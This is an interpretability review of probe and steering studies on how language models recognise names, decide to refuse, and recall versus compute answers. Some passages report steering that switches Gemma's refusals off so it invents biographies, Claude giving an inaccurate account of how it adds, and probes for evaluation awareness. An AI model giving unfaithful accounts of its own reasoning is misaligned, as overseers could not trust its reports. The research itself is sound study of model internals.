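The probes separated real names from invented ones fairly well in every family, but in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 their scores hardly varied with popularity. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the correlation between score and popularity was only 0.11 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on Polish text seems to matter more. With that training, which produced the PLLuM models, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.10 to 0.28 for Mistral NeMo 12B.

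Polish Wikipedia page views are a reasonable guide to what a Polish model was trained on, but a poorer one for a model trained mostly on other languages. The weak correlations for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 therefore don't show that these models lack graded familiarity.

The spread measures did much worse on these names, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.75 at separating real names from invented ones in the largest models. Their near-perfect results in the earlier study evidently depended on using very famous names.

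Familiarity is also more closely linked to accuracy in this broader set. Bielik's largest model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least popular names and 68% for the most popular. Its familiarity score separated names it usually got wrong from those it usually got right with an AUROC of 0.76, and helped predict errors even after Brzezinka accounted for popularity and type of name. Among famous athletes, however, familiarity is a poor predictor of which ones a model will describe correctly.

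### Turning refusals on and off

Brzezinka used Gemma-4-12B to test whether familiarity affects refusals, because the model often refuses. The steering direction was the model's average activations at layer 30 of 48 for famous athletes minus its average for obscure and invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes.

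Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal. They made the text incoherent at the strengths where Brzezinka's direction had turned refusals fully on or off, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. But Brzezinka built and tested the direction on the same athletes, and it may reflect differences in fame, spelling and whether the person exists. The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so the experiment shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that the model's own signal at the end of the question normally does.

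Brzezinka found another direction at layer 44 by comparing refused and answered questions about unfamiliar athletes. Pushing the model away from refusal along this direction cut refusals for these athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing the other way had little effect. Because layer 44 comes after the layer with the familiarity direction, the drop in refusals looks more like a change in the criterion for answering than in familiarity.

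The model's criterion for refusing also depends on what the name refers to. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% for real cities, so a refusal is poor evidence that a name is unfamiliar.

### Graded or all-or-none?

Bielik's correlations with popularity suggest a graded signal. Gemma-4-12B's behaviour also suggests this, since it mostly refused questions about famous athletes when their familiarity scores were relatively low.

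An average score that rises with a name's popularity can come from an all-or-none signal. Suppose a name scores 1 if the model recognises it and 0 if it doesn't. If the model recognises 20% of the least popular names and 90% of the most popular, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, though no name has an intermediate score. Psychologists face a similar problem when they try to distinguish graded recollection from recollection that sometimes fails completely.

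The tools can also make a graded signal look all-or-none. The autoencoders that Ferrando and colleagues used set any feature below a threshold to zero, and the ranking counted only whether each feature was active.

The Karpathy example avoids the problem with averages because the same features were active for both Karpathy and Jordan, at different strengths. Together with the popularity results, this makes a graded signal more likely. The distribution of scores for individual names would be better evidence.

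### Could it be mere word frequency?

"Wilson" and "Brown" are both common names, so the frequency of single words can't easily explain why a model treats "Wilson Brown" as unknown. Even a small, old model can register whether words belong together. *Localising recognition*, a forum post about GPT-2 Small, describes a unit in the first layer that responded to "hot dog" and "George Bush" but not to "Hot cat" or "Shark car". An attention head that feeds this unit focuses on the previous word when the pair is familiar and spreads its attention when it is not.

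The post started from only five familiar and five unfamiliar pairs, but the mechanism then helped find many others, including "Kevin Hart" and "Super Bowl". It also picked out unlikely pairs such as "Samsung Davis" and "electrical flowers". The model seems to learn roughly which words occur together, but also to mistakenly recognize some pairs.

How often words occur together is still a kind of frequency. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the more often a subject and its answer, such as France and Paris, occurred together in training, the more likely a model was to represent their relation in a simple linear form. A familiarity signal should reflect exposure, so depending on frequency is not a problem in itself. The greater concern is that a probe might respond to the spelling of a name, whether or not the name appeared in training.

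Spelling accounts for some of the results. A classifier that used only the letter sequences in Brzezinka's 1,440 names separated real from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes. In the first Bielik study, the spread measures also partly separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should have known almost nothing about either group.

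Yet the same measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at 0.97 to 1.00, so invented spellings can't be the main explanation. Famous athletes might still have more common first names or surnames, which Brzezinka did not control for. Comparing the PLLuM models with their originals helps address this, because the names and their tokenization stayed the same and only the training changed. After that training, the familiarity scores tracked popularity more closely.

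Gottesman and Geva increased LLaMA2 7B's exposure to particular names by training it on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one at a time. On average, the KEEN score for the subject rose by 0.18 and accuracy by 0.16, while scores for other subjects stayed roughly constant. Spelling can't explain the increase, but the paragraphs both repeated the name and taught the model facts, and either could have raised the score.

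## How does recalling an answer differ from computing one inside a model?

Once a familiar name has led a model to attempt an answer, the model still has to recall or compute one. Researchers have traced how models recall facts and do arithmetic by disabling or replacing parts of the network and checking how the output changes. Most of this work uses short prompts and models that are small by current standards. It suggests that recall and computation use a model's layers differently, although computation also relies on memorised pieces.

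Each layer of a standard language model has two main parts. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately, using thousands of units called neurons. The model produces its next word from the activations at the last position, so attention heads must first copy information about any earlier name to that position.

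### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the subject (Beats Music) and the relation (is owned by) together determine the answer, Apple.

In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject at its last token. Geva and colleagues translated the activations at that token into the words they most resembled. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject were related to it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention instead cut it by less than 30%.

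Attention also carries the relation to the last position. Blocking the last position from attending to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to select the answer from the information the model has gathered about the subject. Blocking attention to the subject in those layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

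The heads do more than pass along the strongest association. In 68% of prompts, at least one attention layer's contribution pointed most strongly to the word the model produced, even though that word had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position. In 30% of these cases for GPT-2 XL and 39% for GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the answer. A model's knowledge of a fact is therefore probably spread between early MLPs and later attention heads. Strengthening the familiarity signal for names towards "unknown" also makes such heads attend less to the name.

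Some attention heads largely ignore the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend to the relation and promote many answers that would suit it. In a question about a country's capital, they might promote a range of capitals. These heads help explain why plausible wrong answers appear among a model's top candidates. Early results suggest, however, that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. If a model's memory of the subject contributes nothing, these heads could be enough to produce a guess of the right type.

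### Separating recall from shortcuts and guesses

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, but a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 test items that earlier studies had used to explain how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They found 510 that the model probably answered using heuristics, such as guessing a nationality from a name. In another check, they found 365 whose facts were so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

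The PRISM method collects clearer examples of exact recall, heuristics and guesses. For exact recall, it uses correct answers about popular subjects, provided the answers stay the same when the prompt is reworded and show no sign of a shortcut. For heuristics, it uses consistent answers about invented people, about whom the model can't have memorised anything. Guesses are answers of the right type that change with the wording. A fourth group contains ordinary sentences that don't call for a fact.

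Saynova and colleagues then corrupted the subject in each prompt and restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time, to see which ones could bring back the model's original answer. For exact recall, the most important activations were in middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, as the earlier studies had found. For guesses, late layers at the prompt's last position mattered most, and for heuristics, no single position was decisive.

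When a set contained roughly equal parts exact recall, shortcuts and guesses, its average result looked much like that of exact recall alone. A researcher who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the model had recalled every answer.

Blocking attention to the subject reduced the answer's probability by 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but hardly at all for heuristics. The heuristics result is puzzling, because a model needs the name to guess a nationality from it, but this group also included answers prompted by phrasing alone, which may have dominated the average.

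A small classifier used the results of the restoration experiment to sort answers into the four groups. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. This is promising, but the classifier would be hard to use on a live answer because it requires many altered runs. It may also have partly detected fame rather than how the model reached the answer, because the heuristics examples were about invented people and the recall examples were about popular subjects.

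### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model could recall that 36 + 59 is 95, but Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to compute it. Lindsey and colleagues, building on the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, found two sets of features that work in parallel.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer and another finds its last digit. In the first set, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two sets together give the correct answer.

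Like many people, the model seems to have memorised which last digit each pair of digits produces. The rest of its method differs from the one taught in schools, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model has learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, which don't describe its own process.

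The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model computes the year, because a citation recalled whole shouldn't change to match a different pair of digits.

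A model also has to handle a sum differently when it is only part of a larger problem. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer 9. But the multiplication activates other features that use the 9 as an intermediate result, and the model correctly answers 27.

### Neurons with simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in four open models as the models solved bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produced the answer. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were needed to get the problems right.

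Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule.

Many weak rules can combine to identify one answer. Suppose one neuron favours results between 150 and 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results between 140 and 160. Many numbers fit each rule, but only 158 fits all three.

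To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that followed a given rule. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. The model could still solve many of them because other rules also supported the right answer. In one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer chosen to match a particular problem reduced accuracy to almost zero.

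Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. These heuristics differ from the shortcuts that Saynova and colleagues studied. A model that guesses a person's birthplace from their name isn't using any knowledge of where that person was born, whereas the arithmetic rules use the numbers in the question to narrow down the answer. An answer produced by these rules still counts as computed, even though the model has memorised the rules themselves.

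The finding may depend on how a model represents numbers. The models in the study treated each number up to at least several hundred as one token. A model that splits numbers into digits might use a procedure closer to the school method. The researchers also defined the rules themselves, so they could have missed patterns that are hard for people to recognise.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) followed up on this work by giving three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications.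 Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues infer that failures occur because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because the model uses different machinery for each format. But a probe could already read the answer from the activations in the later layers, so the copying may have transferred a finished answer. The experiment shows that the same neurons help deliver the answer in every format, but it is weaker evidence that they calculate it the same way.

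*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) traces the answer through the 44 layers of GPT-NeoX-20B. Attention brought the numbers to the last position, and MLPs then produced the result. When the numbers and their sum were below 100, the right answer usually became the top candidate around layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, it did so only in the last layer. In GPT-2 XL, which can't do these sums, attention and MLPs did not split the work this way.

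Small sums appear earlier, perhaps because the model recalls some of them, as they are probably more common in training text. Easy calculations could also finish sooner. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms may differ, but the timing alone can't establish this.

Computation is also hard to recognise from its location alone. In arithmetic, the crucial work happens in later MLPs at the last position, but Saynova and colleagues found that guesses depend on late layers at the same position. Activity there may help distinguish computed answers and guesses from exact recall, but telling a computed answer from a guess probably requires further evidence about what the neurons are doing.

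### Two-step questions and their shortcuts

Some factual questions require a model to combine two recalled facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found features for both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

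Alongside the path through Texas, the model had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, presumably because the two cities often appear together in training text. Its answer therefore came partly from computation and partly from a direct association.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to measure how often models can combine facts without relying on shortcuts. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can reach "the United States" by working out that the year was 1984 and then recalling the host, but it might also give that answer because the country often appears near her name in training text.

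To exclude such shortcuts, Yang and colleagues removed questions if the starting name and the answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions. For each model, they also removed questions that it could answer correctly without the name. They then measured how often 41 models answered correctly without writing out the intermediate step, counting only questions for which a model knew both separate facts.

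The best models answered more than 80% of questions correctly when the intermediate result was a country but only about 6% when it was a year. In one of the smaller models, the intermediate result also appeared in the activations more often when it was a country. Models therefore seem to fail at least partly because they don't retrieve the year in a form they can use for the next step.

Writing out the steps raised GPT-4o's overall success rate from 7.6% to 92.8%. The 7.6% figure mostly reflects questions about years, which made up about 96% of the set, while fewer than 200 questions involved a country. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

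Correct answers to two-step questions are poor evidence of computation unless researchers have ruled out direct associations between the starting name and the answer. In an earlier test of two-step reasoning, the name and answer appeared together in a single collection of training text for 85% of the questions. When Yang and colleagues built a version of their own test without safeguards against such shortcuts, the average success rate was about three times as high.

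### Disabling recall or reasoning

If recall and computation use separate parts of a model, damaging the parts used for either one should spare the other. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They identified the parts of Qwen2.5-7B that were most active on factual questions and those most active on reasoning problems, then disabled each set.

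| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This looks like the double dissociation that memory researchers look for, but the study used only 30 questions of each type, so a 15% drop is four or five answers. The results also don't fit the claim that early layers handle recall and later ones handle reasoning. Two of the three layers that consistently favoured reasoning were near the start of the model, and the layers that favoured recall ranged from layer 3 to layer 25.

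The reasoning problems also differed from the factual questions in the kind of text they contained, not just in the process they required. Many were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, in which the model had to infer grammar from translated sentences. Others supplied the relevant facts. For example, one question states that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The two circuits might therefore be specialized for different kinds of text rather than for recall and reasoning.

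Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated parts of a model without first sorting questions into types. They expected a model to use the weights for a general skill on many texts, but the weights for a memorised passage on only a few, so they looked for parts of the weights that mattered little on average.

Their measure is curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction errors grow when its weights change in a particular direction. They split each MLP's weights into components, each of which reads one pattern from the input and writes one pattern to the output. The estimated curvature is:

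curvature of a component ≈ μ × λ

Here μ is how strongly the input pattern appears across a large sample of text, and λ is how sensitive the model's errors are to the output pattern. Both are averages, so a component that is crucial for one memorised passage but irrelevant elsewhere gets a low score.

Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature components from three late layers of OLMo-2 7B and retested the model. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

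| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

The model lost most of its ability to recite but could still reason and find facts in a text. Its recall of rare facts fell more than its recall of common ones. Its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, but it could name a country's largest city about as well as before.

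Editing the model harmed arithmetic even more than recall of facts. In one word problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and found all three numbers, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the arithmetic problems, or that it may need specialised parts for exact calculation that it rarely uses for anything else. The second explanation fits the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, since most of them respond only to particular patterns in the numbers. Each explanation could be true for different problems.

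This experiment doesn't establish separate systems for memory and reasoning. The researchers found no opposite edit that damages logical reasoning but spares recitation. The order of the tasks could come solely from how many other tasks use the same weights. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers chose which layers to edit by checking how well each choice suppressed recitation.

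### Two kinds of process or a continuum?

In the clearest cases, information moves through the model differently during recall than during computation. In recall, the model gathers facts at the subject's position, and attention extracts one of them. In arithmetic, attention brings the numbers to the last position, and MLPs there produce an answer that wasn't stored with either number.

Recall and computation overlap. Claude's addition relies on memorised pairs of digits, and a two-step question requires the model to recall two facts. Such an answer is computed because the model combines stored pieces according to the question instead of retrieving the whole answer at once. How much it has to combine varies, which fits the continuum that Wang and colleagues proposed. Merullo and colleagues also place tasks on a spectrum from memorisation to reasoning.

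On their spectrum, however, arithmetic was further from logical reasoning than factual recall was, so the spectrum doesn't run from recalled answers to computed ones. How specialised a model's weights are and how much it computes seem to be different properties. This is a problem for any single measure that runs from memorisation to reasoning, including the reasoning direction that some researchers have found in models' activations.

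For an individual answer, replacing an intermediate result is a more direct test. If the answer changes to match, as it did when the California features replaced those for Texas, the model was using that result. Even then, calling the answer either recalled or computed may be incomplete, because the direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer.

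## Do probes detect the process or the type of question?

Replacing parts of a model's activations can reveal how it reached an answer, but this takes many runs with different replacements. A probe would be much quicker because it needs only the activations from one ordinary run. Several papers report probes that almost perfectly separate questions that require reasoning from questions that require memory. But a sum and a question about a capital city also differ in vocabulary, length and subject, and a probe could use any of these differences without detecting how the model finds its answer.

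### A direction from memory to reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of this kind. They studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sorted questions into two groups. The reasoning group included school mathematics problems from GSM8K and its translated version, MGSM. The memory group included factual questions from PopQA and humanities questions from C-Eval, a Chinese exam.

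Questions for both groups came from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with ten options each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each one from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it needed. Questions rated above 0.5 went into the reasoning group and the rest into the memory group.

Hong and colleagues then averaged each group's activations at the last token of the question, just before the model starts to answer. At each layer, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

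r = average activations (reasoning questions) − average activations (memory questions)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for reasoning questions and (1, 1) for memory questions. Subtracting the second average from the first would give the direction (2, 0), so a new question's position along it would depend only on the first activation. A real layer has thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

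In the middle layers, most reasoning questions fell on one side of the direction and most memory questions on the other, in both English and Chinese. The further an MMLU-Pro question lay towards the reasoning side, the higher GPT-4o tended to rate it (rank correlation 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B). Programming problems, which probably need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

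To test whether the direction affects answers, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × r

Steering used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for memory questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
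| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the direction controls a switch between reasoning and memorisation. Steering along it improves accuracy, but most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro, and those on PopQA and GSM8K are mostly one or two percentage points.

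### What the labels describe

The labels are based on what a question seems to require, so they don't show whether the model guessed, recalled or computed the answer. Before steering, LLaMA3-8B answered only a third of the PopQA questions correctly, so it apparently didn't recall the right fact for most of these "memory" questions. Its failed attempts still counted toward the average for memory, so the memory group mixed familiarity-driven answers with properly recalled ones.

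The researchers also recorded the activations before the models answered. The models could write up to 200 tokens in reply, so when they worked through a problem in writing, much of the computation happened after the recording. In those cases, the direction could only detect that a model was preparing to compute.

GPT-4o's ratings are a poor guide to process too. Its instructions were to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step. The bottom of the scale covered both factual recall and inference in the humanities. One worked example is a legal question about an injured neighbour. It is described as needing several steps of reasoning but rated 0.35, which would put it in the memory group.

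The direction's correlation of 0.84 with these ratings could arise largely because it tracks numbers and subject matter. Some correlation was also inevitable, because Hong and colleagues calculated the direction from MMLU-Pro questions they had sorted using the same ratings.

The steering results have a similar weakness, because the researchers used the label to decide which way to push. They chose the α that worked best on separate validation questions, which makes losses unlikely, and they did not test random directions for comparison. They also steered LLaMA3-8B on 184 questions that it had answered wrongly and whose positions along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's ratings. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21%, but it could not have fallen, and a model that switched at random to one of the other nine options would get about 11% right.

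Hong and colleagues' best evidence about process comes from GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details. The type of question stays the same, but a model is less likely to have memorised the answers. Steering models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on these versions than on GSM8K. Weak steering in the same direction slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and were recalling the answers.

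This result is expected if the direction supports computation more than recall. But the altered problems may also be harder, in which case many kinds of disturbance would hurt performance on them more. Steering with random directions would have helped test whether difficulty explains the result.

### How much do the words give away?

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Shaheen Nabi measured how well simple features of the text predict the same kind of label. Nabi first compared competition mathematics problems with PopQA questions, but the mathematics problems were so much longer that a classifier using only length reached an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing questions of nearly equal length solved this but left only 20 questions.

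Nabi therefore drew 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions from four datasets, matching the overall distribution of lengths. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, is very small, with 28 layers and 1,024 activations per token at each layer.

| Information used by the classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 65% | 0.66 |
| Words in the question | 96% | 0.99 |
| One direction in the activations | 99.75% | 1.00 |
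| All the activations at one layer | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| All the activations, with shuffled labels | 49% | 0.48 |

A single direction inside the model misclassified one of the 400 questions, and a classifier given only the words misclassified 16, so the wording alone was almost enough to separate the groups. The direction already had an AUROC of about 0.99 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing beyond the words themselves. Nabi therefore claims only that the direction separates these groups of questions, and does not call it a reasoning mechanism.

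The shuffled-label control shows that the probe could not do well on arbitrary labels. It doesn't rule out that the probe relies on the words in the questions, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to those words as well as to the process.

Nabi also argues that the distinction is close to one-dimensional, since a probe using all 1,024 activations did no better than one direction. But both scores were at or near the maximum, so the larger probe had little or no room to improve. Many directions can separate two groups of questions that are this far apart. In some middle layers, the direction between the two groups' averages differed considerably from the direction the probe learned, yet both separated the groups almost perfectly.

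The words in a request don't explain every result of this kind. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models to predict whether a request needed only retrieval, like naming the element with the symbol Fe, or some transformation, like adding up stamps in several books. They also trained probes to predict whether the request needed outside information and whether it would change something, such as a booking. For half of the training data, they wrote requests of every type for each scenario, so that the subject would not reveal the label.

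On a test set that included subjects missing from those scenarios, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified retrieval or transformation 97% of the time. Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests looking up live data, but the request itself contains the answer. On these requests, the probes got all three properties right 20 to 24 percentage points more often than the best text-based classifier. The text-based classifiers included one that used a separate neural network's representation of each request's meaning.

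The probes therefore detected more than vocabulary. But the labels still describe what a request requires, and a model can represent that a problem needs arithmetic and then answer it from memory. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes that identify eight reasoning operations in a model's written reasoning also did better than classifiers based on words or on position in the text, though a few cue words for each operation might account for part of their success.

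Another approach keeps the question format constant. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compared subjects within MMLU-Pro, where every question is multiple choice. They measured how much a model's activations change from one token of its answer to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change the representation most. In Qwen3-0.6B, the changes were larger in correct answers than in incorrect ones. The gap was wide in mathematics and physics but narrow in history and law.

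The measure also predicted correctness among answers of similar length in a separate test with Qwen3-4B, so length doesn't seem to explain its success. But Furuya and Tanimura grouped questions by subject and put business and economics with history, even though business and economics questions can require calculation. Their measure may reflect how much work a model does while writing an answer, but it has not been compared with independent evidence that a particular answer was recalled or computed.

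### When the dataset is the label

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, argue that this kind of success can come entirely from the format of the questions. They studied three types of reasoning rather than recall and computation. Deduction applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. They took 250 deduction questions from the LogiQA dataset, 250 induction questions from ARC-Challenge and 250 abduction questions from αNLI.

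Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe that identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers. They then used regression to predict the activations from the question's dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. When they subtracted this prediction from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

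This looks decisive, but every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC-Challenge and every abductive one from αNLI. Removing the effect of the dataset therefore removes the effect of the reasoning type too. Leaving aside the other two features, the regression amounts to:

remaining activations ≈ activations − average activations for that dataset

Suppose the model really did use three kinds of reasoning, one for each dataset, and one activation measured this perfectly, averaging 2, 5 and 9 in the three datasets. Subtracting each dataset's average would make all three averages zero. A linear probe relies mainly on differences between these averages, so its accuracy would fall to around chance whether it had been detecting format, subject or reasoning.

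The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The experiment shows that this design can't distinguish a signal of reasoning from a signal of the dataset, but not that a signal of reasoning is absent. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the regression may have removed genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but left that analysis for later work. The probe was still almost perfect when they compared only LogiQA and ARC-Challenge, which both offer four options, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.

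In another check, they report that a classifier using only the number of options was right 33.3% of the time, which is puzzling. αNLI was the only dataset with two options, so such a classifier should identify all αNLI questions and guess between the other two datasets, for an accuracy of about 67%.

Sahoo and colleagues offer two further arguments that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. They compared its written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the intended type for 42.5% of answers. This match is weak but, with several hundred answers, probably better than chance. They also steered the model from one type towards another on at most 15 questions it had got wrong. It then answered 40% correctly, compared with an average of 32% when steered in 20 random directions.

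Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives a p-value of 6/21, or 0.286. The lowest possible p-value with 20 random directions is 1/21, or 0.048, which would have required the chosen direction to beat them all. An experiment this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Does the direction survive further training?

A probe may stop working after a developer updates the model. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained further on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Nabi recalculated the direction in the new version and measured the cosine of the angle between it and the original, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

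Across the layers, the average cosine was only 0.45 (an angle of about 63 degrees), and the lowest was 0.17, near the middle of the model. A probe trained on the new version still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, but the direction that separated them best had changed.

Nabi did not test the old direction on the new model, so we don't know whether it would have failed. A direction with a cosine of 0.45 to the new one can still perform well. Suppose the two groups are six standard deviations apart along the new direction and equally spread out in every direction. They would be 2.7 standard deviations apart along the old one (6 × 0.45), which gives an AUROC of about 0.97.

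Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) had already run this test in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found almost no change, although Nabi describes the direction's stability as an untested assumption. They calculated a similar direction in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, then used it during reinforcement learning to give extra reward for varied, correct answers on the reasoning side. By the end of training, the direction had moved only 5.75 degrees in the smaller model and 4.86 in the larger one. In the smaller model, the original direction's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 92.4%.

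The two results are hard to compare. Xia and colleagues controlled the training, made small updates with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and read only the last layer. Nabi averaged over all 28 layers and used a version trained by someone else, so unknown details of its training may explain some of the movement.

Studies of other properties also give mixed results:

| Property or setting | What happened after further training |
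|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Probes from a base model still worked in models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, although the activations had rotated |
| Whether the model is being tested | The cosine was 0.72 to 0.83 between the base model and later versions, but at least 0.998 among the later versions |
| Authorship of a text | Probes still worked on tokens within the text, but the information at the answer position was reorganised |
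| A model still in training | Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps |

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the first result, which shows that a probe can still work after the geometry changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports the cosines, which suggest that the first round of training after the base model can matter more than later rounds.

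The authorship result from *Represented but misread* (2026) is the most relevant to a reasoning direction, because Hong and colleagues and Nabi both took their readings where the answer begins. In four of the six model families, even probes trained on the updated model did worse at that position on at least one set of texts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the sharpest decline, but also a remedy, which is to give both versions of the model the same inputs and fit a formula that converts one version's activations into the other's. This restored the probes in all nine cases without new labels.

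### Controls that could identify the process

The most useful control would use the same kind of wording in both groups of questions. A researcher could write several hundred multiplication problems and train a model on a random half until it had memorised the answers. The two halves would not differ systematically in length, vocabulary or subject, so a classifier that saw only the text should perform at chance. If a probe could separate the halves, it would have to be using something the model had learned.

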